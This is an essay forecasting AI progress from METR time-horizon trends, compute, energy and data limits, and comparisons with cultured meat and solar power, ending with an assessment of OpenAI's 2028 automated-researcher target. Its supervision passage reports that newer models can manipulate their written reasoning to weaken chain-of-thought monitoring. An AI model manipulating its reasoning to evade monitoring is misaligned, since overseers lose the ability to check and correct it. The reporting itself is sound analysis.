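The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers. The last row is from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

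Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about six hours by November 2026. The actual horizon was four and a half times that, because the trend sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had already noted that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with new tasks, left the long-run figure unchanged at 196 days, so the faster pace was recent.

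Some of the earlier progress may also have been easier than it looked. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models had horizons beyond this range by early 2025, so it can't explain why they have since improved faster.

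The apparent slowdown in the last two rows of the table is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months for nine months would have raised the figure from 12 hours to nearly 70, not 27. But the older set was running out of hard problems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in that set took people eight hours or less. As a result, the Opus 4.6 estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The new tasks are longer and harder.

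Because of this uncertainty, Cotra misjudged the horizon twice in one year, possibly in opposite directions. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed over 100 hours. The January forecast now looks closer, at least for public models on the new tasks. About a dozen METR staff had earlier estimated, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. A result of 27 hours fits those odds well.

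### A working month, in nine months or eighteen

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 27 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 27) = 2.6

That takes about nine months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or about eighteen at the older pace of seven months. The table also gives the dates for higher success rates, assuming the curve keeps the same steepness.

| Success on month-long tasks | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
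|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 80% | 4.9 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 99% | 10.2 | December 2029 | November 2032 |

The choice of success rate matters more than the choice between the two trends. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, which is after the first date in the table but before all the others. The company has not given a success rate for this target.

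These are conditional estimates, and their conditions are easier to list than to check:

- Whatever has shortened the doubling time since 2024 keeps working.
- Month-long tasks are hard for AI in the same way as day-long tasks, only more so.
- Progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them, if the forecast is about real jobs.
- Companies can keep adding computing power and the other inputs at something like the recent rate.
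- Companies and governments choose not to slow down.

The second condition could fail in a direction that helps AI. Cotra argues that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Five people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but they can split a month's work on a shopping site into a checkout page, an inventory panel and so on. If most year-long projects are bundles of two-week tasks, AI agents that reliably complete two-week tasks could, in principle, work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months.

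The third condition is the weakest. METR tested it in November by including tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

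Even if all the conditions hold, METR may struggle to prove it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost over $1 million. With month-long tasks, the same work would take 16,700 hours and cost more than $5 million at the same hourly rate. It would also take at least a month to finish, and the models would have improved again by then.

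### The same curve on OpenAI's own work

OpenAI's success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents provide a rough check on METR's numbers. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's curve to these rates, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of METR's figure. The March rates, 23% and 13%, give about 50 minutes. Between March and October, the horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled roughly every five months, slower than METR's current trend but faster than its old one.

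On the same fitted curves, the 80% horizon, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, barely moved, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These figures extrapolate the curves to tasks far shorter than the ones used to fit them, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines company data in more detail and reaches a similar conclusion. Its central estimate of the 80% horizon works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 for Google.

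In Naam's most dramatic comparison, an extrapolation of METR's chart gives a horizon 133 times OpenAI's. Converting scores from another index of AI ability into METR's units gives almost 27 hours at 80% success, but METR's own estimate of 27 hours is for 50% success. If success falls with task length as steeply as in METR's first study, the 80% horizon would be about five and a half hours, or 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Comparing the same models, Naam gets a ratio of 33. The gap is still large, but most of the 133 comes from the extrapolation method.

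Part of the remaining difference may come from how people's time is counted. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the code. In its first study, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. OpenAI's estimates are presumably for its own researchers, who know the code well, so a task that OpenAI counts as two hours might count as a day or more at METR. Some of OpenAI's tasks may also be impossible to complete as described, which would limit the agents' success rate however good they were.

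Someone planning to use AI inside a company should therefore start from the lower figure, 2.2 hours. Reaching a 50% horizon of 167 hours from there would take 6.2 doublings, or almost two years at METR's pace and two and a half at OpenAI's.

### What has to keep growing

METR's chart leaves out the inputs to AI progress, so its trend line can't show when one of them will run short. One source of the recent speed-up is probably limited. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that worked. This second stage used to take a very small share of the computing. If a company raises that share from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computing with no increase in the total. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. *METR Time Horizons*, written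 in early 2026, predicted that progress would slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Cultured-meat companies made a comparable one-time saving when they switched from drug-grade to food-grade ingredients.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grows fourfold and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, spending has to roughly triple every year. A training run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would then cost nearly $300 billion by 2030, which is about 1% of American GDP and roughly Cotra's ceiling. Money is likely to slow this trend within about four years, unless AI earns enough to pay for the increase. Investors could also lose patience much earlier, as they did with cultured meat. The nine-month forecast is at less risk, because spending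 would have to little more than double by then, and the largest companies have already signed contracts for much of the computing.

**Electricity.** The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 2024 figure but still just under 3% of all electricity. The strain is greater at individual sites. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, with demand doubling every year. If one run needed 16 gigawatts in 2030 and demand kept doubling, a run in 2035 would need more than the roughly 480 gigawatts the whole United States uses on average, so the trend has to end before then. Grid connections and gas turbines can take years to arrive, so a company that orders them late could fall behind the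 trend sooner.

Factories for advanced chips also take years to build, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 is thought to have used, would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered electricity and chip manufacturing the tightest constraints. A war over Taiwan, where most of these chips are made, would quickly change that conclusion.

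The stock of human writing available for training is limited. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Some models released in 2025 had already trained on 36 trillion tokens, about three doublings short of that total. The limit has not slowed progress so far. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text they have not seen before. Since February 2026, that measure has fallen about seven times as fast as in the previous four years. This is weak evidence about writing in general, because the test text is OpenAI's own code and the fast period covers less than a year. But if OpenAI had run out of useful data, it would expect the measure to fall more slowly than before.

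Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human text, because a model can learn from its own attempts if they can be graded. A business strategy or a new line of research is much harder to grade than a proof or a program, so data will probably run short in those areas first.

**Research effort.** People have to find new improvements as old ones run out, and AI now does part of that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If so, research effort would grow along with the models instead of with the number of trained people. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns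 that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be read in more than one way. The lack of a visible bottleneck is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a shortage of computing for experiments might show up only once AI had taken over most of the other work.

### Is there anything like a cell's metabolic limit?

The cost of running a chip does have a physical minimum, because erasing one bit of information takes some energy however well engineers design the circuit, and moving signals along wires takes more. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that current types of chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching such limits. That is fewer than eight doublings, so better hardware can't keep lowering the cost of an operation forever.

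But this limit applies to operations, and nobody knows how few operations a given piece of thinking requires. Cotra's biological estimates don't supply a minimum either. The brain shows that about 20 watts is enough for human thought, but a better design might need less. Evolutionary history likewise suggests only how much computing would be enough.

Slow feedback may be the closest equivalent to a metabolic limit. Some results take a fixed amount of time to arrive, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, and faster chips don't shorten the wait. Bio Anchors assumed that skills with slow feedback would take far more computing to learn. Models can now do day-long tasks, though as far as anyone outside the companies knows, they weren't trained mainly on tasks that long, so skills learned on short tasks seem to carry over somewhat to longer ones. The trend line can't show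 whether they also carry over to work that takes months to judge, and METR's results on judgment tasks are a reason to doubt it.

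## What the cases share, where they differ and what to check in a roadmap

In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forecaster Eli Lifland listed his reasons for hesitating to believe that dangerous AI might arrive soon. One he thought might be justified was that people often expect new technologies too early, and he linked to the record of missed dates in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*. He gave this reason limited weight and added that some past forecasts had been too cautious. He still considered AI the largest known risk to humanity's survival.

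Others have both likened AI to cultured meat and contrasted the two. People arguing about AI risk have listed cultured meat alongside molecular nanotechnology, which some enthusiasts expected by 2010, as a technology whose believers fooled themselves. Patel (2025) titled an interview with Lewis Bollard, who directs farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts a collapse in AI investment and argues that it would be a strong sign that optimism about AI was misplaced. A collapse would be weaker evidence than that, because investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as many did on internet companies in 2000.

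One industry is also a poor sample, as readers of Dullaghan's post objected. One reader suggested algal fuel, rockets and plant-based meat for comparison. Anders Sandberg said the forecasters had misjudged the rate of progress but perhaps not the eventual outcome. Someone who dismisses AI because cultured meat came late could make the opposite mistake and assume that a delayed technology will never arrive.

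### Solar power beat its forecasts and biofuels fell short

In 2022 Way and colleagues at Oxford published an analysis of 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline takes less than a quarter off a cost and a 15% decline takes off four fifths, so the average projection for 2020 was nearly four times the actual cost. The modellers were not selling solar panels, so like the outside forecasters of AI, they had little to gain from predicting an early date, and they were still badly wrong.

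Extending the past trend in solar panel costs gave better forecasts. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that panels have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. They add that a few people extrapolated the trend early on but got little attention. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) projected a decline of roughly 10% a year to 2030, with wide error bars because prices had departed from the trend in the early 2000s. It also cites a survey in which experts estimated the probability that panels would cost less than $0.30 per watt in 2030, aסprice they had already fallen below by 2023, when they cost about $0.26.

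The choice of forecasting formula hardly mattered. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared a fixed percentage fall in cost per year with the output-based experience curve that Tubb and Seba used for cultured meat. For solar panels, both gave a decline of about 11% a year, because output had been growing exponentially. Solar forecasters had decades of sales to fit the formula to, which Tubb and Seba lacked.

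Cellulosic biofuel, which is made from stalks, leaves and wood, did far worse than its supporters hoped. In 2007 the US Congress required 500 million gallons of it in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. Producers registered about 20,000 gallons in 2012. Regulators cut the 2022 requirement to 630 million, and nearly all the fuel that counted toward it was gas from landfills and farms. The industry fell short despite careful cost analysis. In 2011 Humbird and colleagues put ethanol from maize stalks and leaves at $2.15 per gallon in a mature plant, but the industry never ran enough plants to test that figure. DuPont opened a plant in Iowa in 2015 to make 30 million gallons a year and closed it two years later. Algal fuel did no better. Exxon Mobil pledged up to $600 million for it in 2009 and pulled out in early 2023, after spending more than $350 million.

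Wind power lies between the two and shows one way a good trend can mislead. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. Suppose a wind farm costs $1,300 per kilowatt, half of it for turbines. If the total keeps falling at its past rate of about 3% a year, it will be roughly $570 after 27 years. If only the turbines get cheaper, it will still be about $870, and it can never fall below $650. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect solar electricity to reach about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, or $12 to $15 if its growth slows, while wind levels off toward $35. Separating the costs in this way avoids the mistake Tubb and Seba made when they based their cost curve for meat on the price of growth medium.

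Baumgärtner and Farmer also cite tests on about 60 technologies in which trend lines like these beat several other methods. But a technology needs years of sales before anyone can plot its price, so those tests probably include few failures like algal fuel.

### Which past technology does AI resemble?

The choice of comparison can decide whether a forecast seems credible before anyone looks at the roadmap, and advocates know which comparisons help their case. Roberts (2026), in *Can fake meat help solve climate change?*, introduces Bruce Friedrich of GFI as arguing that new kinds of meat can compete with the old on price and taste, as renewables now do with fossil fuels. Mellon preferred a comparison with computer chips. Both comparisons make cultured meat look more promising than it is, because it has to consist of animal cells and is therefore bound by their limits, whereas a solar panel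 doesn't have to work like a leaf.

It is safer to compare the features that made earlier forecasts succeed or fail.

| | Cultured meat | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | About a week for a batch, three years for Believer's factory | Half an hour for a small experiment, months for a new model |
| Cost of one more copy | Medium, tank time and labour for every kilogram | Almost nothing for the model, chips and electricity for each answer |
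| Known physical limits | Amino acids per kilogram, cells per litre | Energy per operation, but no known minimum number of operations per task |
| Revenue | Small sales, some at a loss | $16.8 billion in one quarter for Anthropic |
| Outside measurement | Very little | Extensive for released models, rare for work inside companies |
| Past errors | 80 of 90 due launch dates missed, all too early | Outside forecasters mostly too slow, company leaders wrong in both directions |

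AI has the advantage in every row, and on the price of a fixed task it looks much more like solar power than biofuel. It has years of price data, many sellers, and customers whose payments fund further development. It would be a mistake to discount a forecast of cheaper AI answers because cultured meat stayed expensive.

The advantage shrinks when the claim is about long, open-ended work. Anthropic's agents made 150 attempts at training a small model, but no company can do that with its largest model, or wait for 150 research programmes to prove worthwhile. When trials are slow, expensive and hard to judge, an AI project starts to resemble a first factory, even though the product is software. Revenue doesn't help to assess such claims either, because it reflects demand for models customers can already buy, and nobody yet sells a system that runs a research programme by itself. The right comparison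 therefore depends on the claim, and different claims in one company's roadmap may need different comparisons.

### Eight questions for a roadmap

The cases suggest eight checks.

1. Who gains if people believe the claim? Cultured-meat founders gave early dates while raising money, and AI leaders do too. A motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false.
2. Is it a target or a prediction? "We aim to" and "we may" leave out how likely the result is. A probability is best, and money the company has committed on the same assumption is some substitute.
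3. What did someone measure, and at what scale? Believer Meats had experience with 300-litre tanks when it built a factory with 20,000-litre ones. In AI, scale often means how long and how vague a task is.
4. What did the demonstration cost in full? The total should include labour, failed attempts and the time people spend checking. OpenAI's o3 needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle for its best score.
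5. Which assumptions does the claim multiply together? They have to be compatible as well as likely. CE Delft combined dense cultures with large cells and left no room in the tank for liquid.
6. What has to improve at once, and does each part have a record of improving? One part that never gets cheaper or better can set a limit for the whole, as installation does for wind.
7. Who decides whether the company has succeeded?
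8. What result would count as failure? A useful answer needs a date, a threshold and, for AI, a success rate.

### Trying them on old claims

A list drawn from failures will naturally find fault with failures. The table also includes claims that came true.

| Claim | Result | Checks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis Meats, 2017: grocery prices by 2021 | Wrong | Gain, target, scale, full cost, assumptions, joint improvement |
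| Tubb and Seba, 2019: cultured beef on sale in 2022 | Wrong | Scale, full cost, joint improvement |
| Tubb and Seba, 2019: growth medium under ten cents a litre by 2030 | Close by 2026 | Scale, joint improvement |
| Friedrich, 2018: expensive products within two to three years | Right | Gain, assumptions |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong | Gain, scale, assumptions, who decides, failure |
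| OpenAI, 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements | Gain, target, scale, full cost, assumptions, who decides, failure |
| METR, 2025: task lengths doubling every seven months | Too slow | None |

The checks did a poor job of separating the claims that came true from those that didn't. The claim that fails seven of the eight checks came true, at least on OpenAI's definition. METR's trend, the only one to pass all eight, was too slow. Extended to November 2026, it gives a task length less than a quarter of the actual one. Among the other six claims, the checks on scale, full cost and joint improvement each classify four correctly. The remaining five checks each classify three correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin. Six claims are too few to show that any check is better than another, and whoever fills in such a table already knows which claims came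 true. A fairer test would give people several hundred old claims from many industries, with names and dates removed, and have them apply the checks before seeing the results. One reader of Dullaghan's post proposed a similar test, in which skilled forecasters would predict how accurate different groups' statements turn out to be.

Several checks would have rejected sound forecasts. In 1990, a reader checking for scale would have found almost no solar power in the world. A reader checking for joint improvement would have found that panels, wiring and installation all had to get cheaper together, which they later did. The second check is fairer to solar power if the reader asks whether each part has a record of improving instead of counting the parts. But Baumgärtner and Farmer have data on the parts other than panels only from 2000, so a reader in 1990 would still have had no clear answer.

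The check on full cost fails in a different way. A reader who learned in December 2024 what o3 had cost per puzzle could have dismissed the result as a stunt, but the price soon fell sharply. A high cost is a reason to check how fast it is falling. A decade of falling computing costs suggested that AI's costs would drop substantially, whereas nothing suggested that the cost per portion of cultured chicken grown in two-litre bottles would do so without a different process.

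Multiplying assumptions can also make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of 11%, and a critic can always find ten steps. Some writers on AI object to such estimates because there may be several routes to the same result. In cultured meat, for example, cheaper amino acids removed the need for the soy hydrolysate that Humbird had thought essential.

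A reader should therefore not treat the number of failed checks as a probability. If a claim fails most of them, the reader has little to go on besides the company's word, and the best guide is then how similar claims by similar companies have turned out. The questions about who decides and what counts as failure hardly help predict whether a system will arrive, but without answers to them nobody can agree afterwards on whether it did.

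### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI has described what it wants by March 2028 in at least four ways. In October 2025, Pachocki described the goal as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects, according to The Decoder. In the same livestream, Altman said the goal was "a true automated AI researcher", and to "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* of an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its staff. In September 2026, OpenAI again described the goal as an automated researcher, but one that would work under human supervision.

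The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted the June wording as a retreat from full autonomy, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. That is a fair reading of the sentence about March 2028, although Altman and Pachocki still listed an automated researcher as the first of the company's three goals. The difference matters because OpenAI may already have met the weaker version of the goal. In October 2026 its agents worked 5.7 days for every day a person worked, or 85% of the total working time. But AI did only a minimal share of the high-level planning when OpenAI last reported it. If OpenAI is free to choose between these measures, it could say it has met the goal today or say in 2028 that it hasn't.

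**Who gains.** OpenAI gains, because it needs investors to fund its computing. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 pointed out in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) that OpenAI confidentially filed a draft for a share sale on the day it published the June plan. In September Altman told CNBC that there was no timeline for the sale, according to Constantin. Yet the June plan's wording was softer than before, the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI were simply hyping its prospects to investors. The legal risks of a share sale may explain the change, or OpenAI may have changed its mind about what it wants.

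**Target or prediction.** OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is still a target. The June version says "may", and the September post reports "strong progress" without a probability. OpenAI has spent heavily on computing that an automated researcher would use, but it could also sell that computing to customers, so the spending is weak evidence for the date.

OpenAI measured its October success rates on tasks of two to eight hours, while a research project can take months. The table extends the 50% horizons on OpenAI's tasks and on METR's to March 2028.

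| Starting point | Doubling time | 50% horizon in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours, OpenAI's tasks | 5 months | about 23 hours |
| 2.2 hours, OpenAI's tasks | 3.6 months | about 58 hours |
| 27 hours, METR's tasks | 3.6 months | about 590 hours |

That is between three working days and three and a half working months, and only at a 50% success rate. The upper figure would make an automated researcher plausible, while the lower one would give OpenAI a much better intern.

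**Full cost.** At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would cost about $600,000 a year at list prices, assuming 250 working days. OpenAI has not published what an automated researcher would cost to run. In his original post, Altman wrote that the intern alone would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, but the September announcement doesn't include that detail. Judging by what happened to o3's cost, a very high cost in March 2028 would probably not last, so it should count against the claim only if OpenAI says the system is already cheaper than people.

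The target also assumes that models will keep improving on long tasks, learn to choose good questions, get enough computing for their experiments and remain safe enough for OpenAI to run. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 41%. But they are not independent. Better models may also develop better judgement, which would raise the figure, but they may be harder to supervise, which would lower it.

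Supervision is the part most likely to act as installation costs do in wind power. OpenAI checks its agents partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Kahn reports Pachocki's view that this method is becoming less reliable, because the newest models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problem well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer". Models have a record of improving at long tasks, but their record on research judgement is short and mixed, and reading their reasoning is becoming a worse way to supervise them. The March 2028 target therefore does worse than the intern target on the check for joint improvement, because the intern target mainly required models to get better at something they were already getting better at.

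So far, OpenAI decides whether it has met its own goals. It announced the intern "according to our measurements", and Altman's October answer suggests that it will also define what counts as the researcher. The company has said that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress on automated research. Such a law would give outsiders more numbers, but someone other than the company would still have to judge them.

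OpenAI hasn't said **what would count as failure**. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* criticizes forecasters' tendency to reinterpret or postpone the AI predictions they miss, and OpenAI's target has four wordings, which makes that easy. A better version might read: "By 31 March 2028 our system will choose and complete 100 research projects, each of which would take a skilled person a month, without human help after the start. Outside reviewers, who will not know which projects are the system's, will rate at least 40 of the system's projects as good as our researchers' work." A system that succeeds on half of such projects would have about a 98% chance of passing this test, and one that succeeds on 30% would have about a 2% chance.

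OpenAI would also have to say in advance how it will treat a deliberate delay. If it misses its March 2028 target and says it held back for safety, outsiders could use figures like those in its September post to check whether it slowed its research or moved the chips to another model. The post reports that in the week after OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, the computing it assigned to training experiments with models of that class fell 59%. Computing for other models rose 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.
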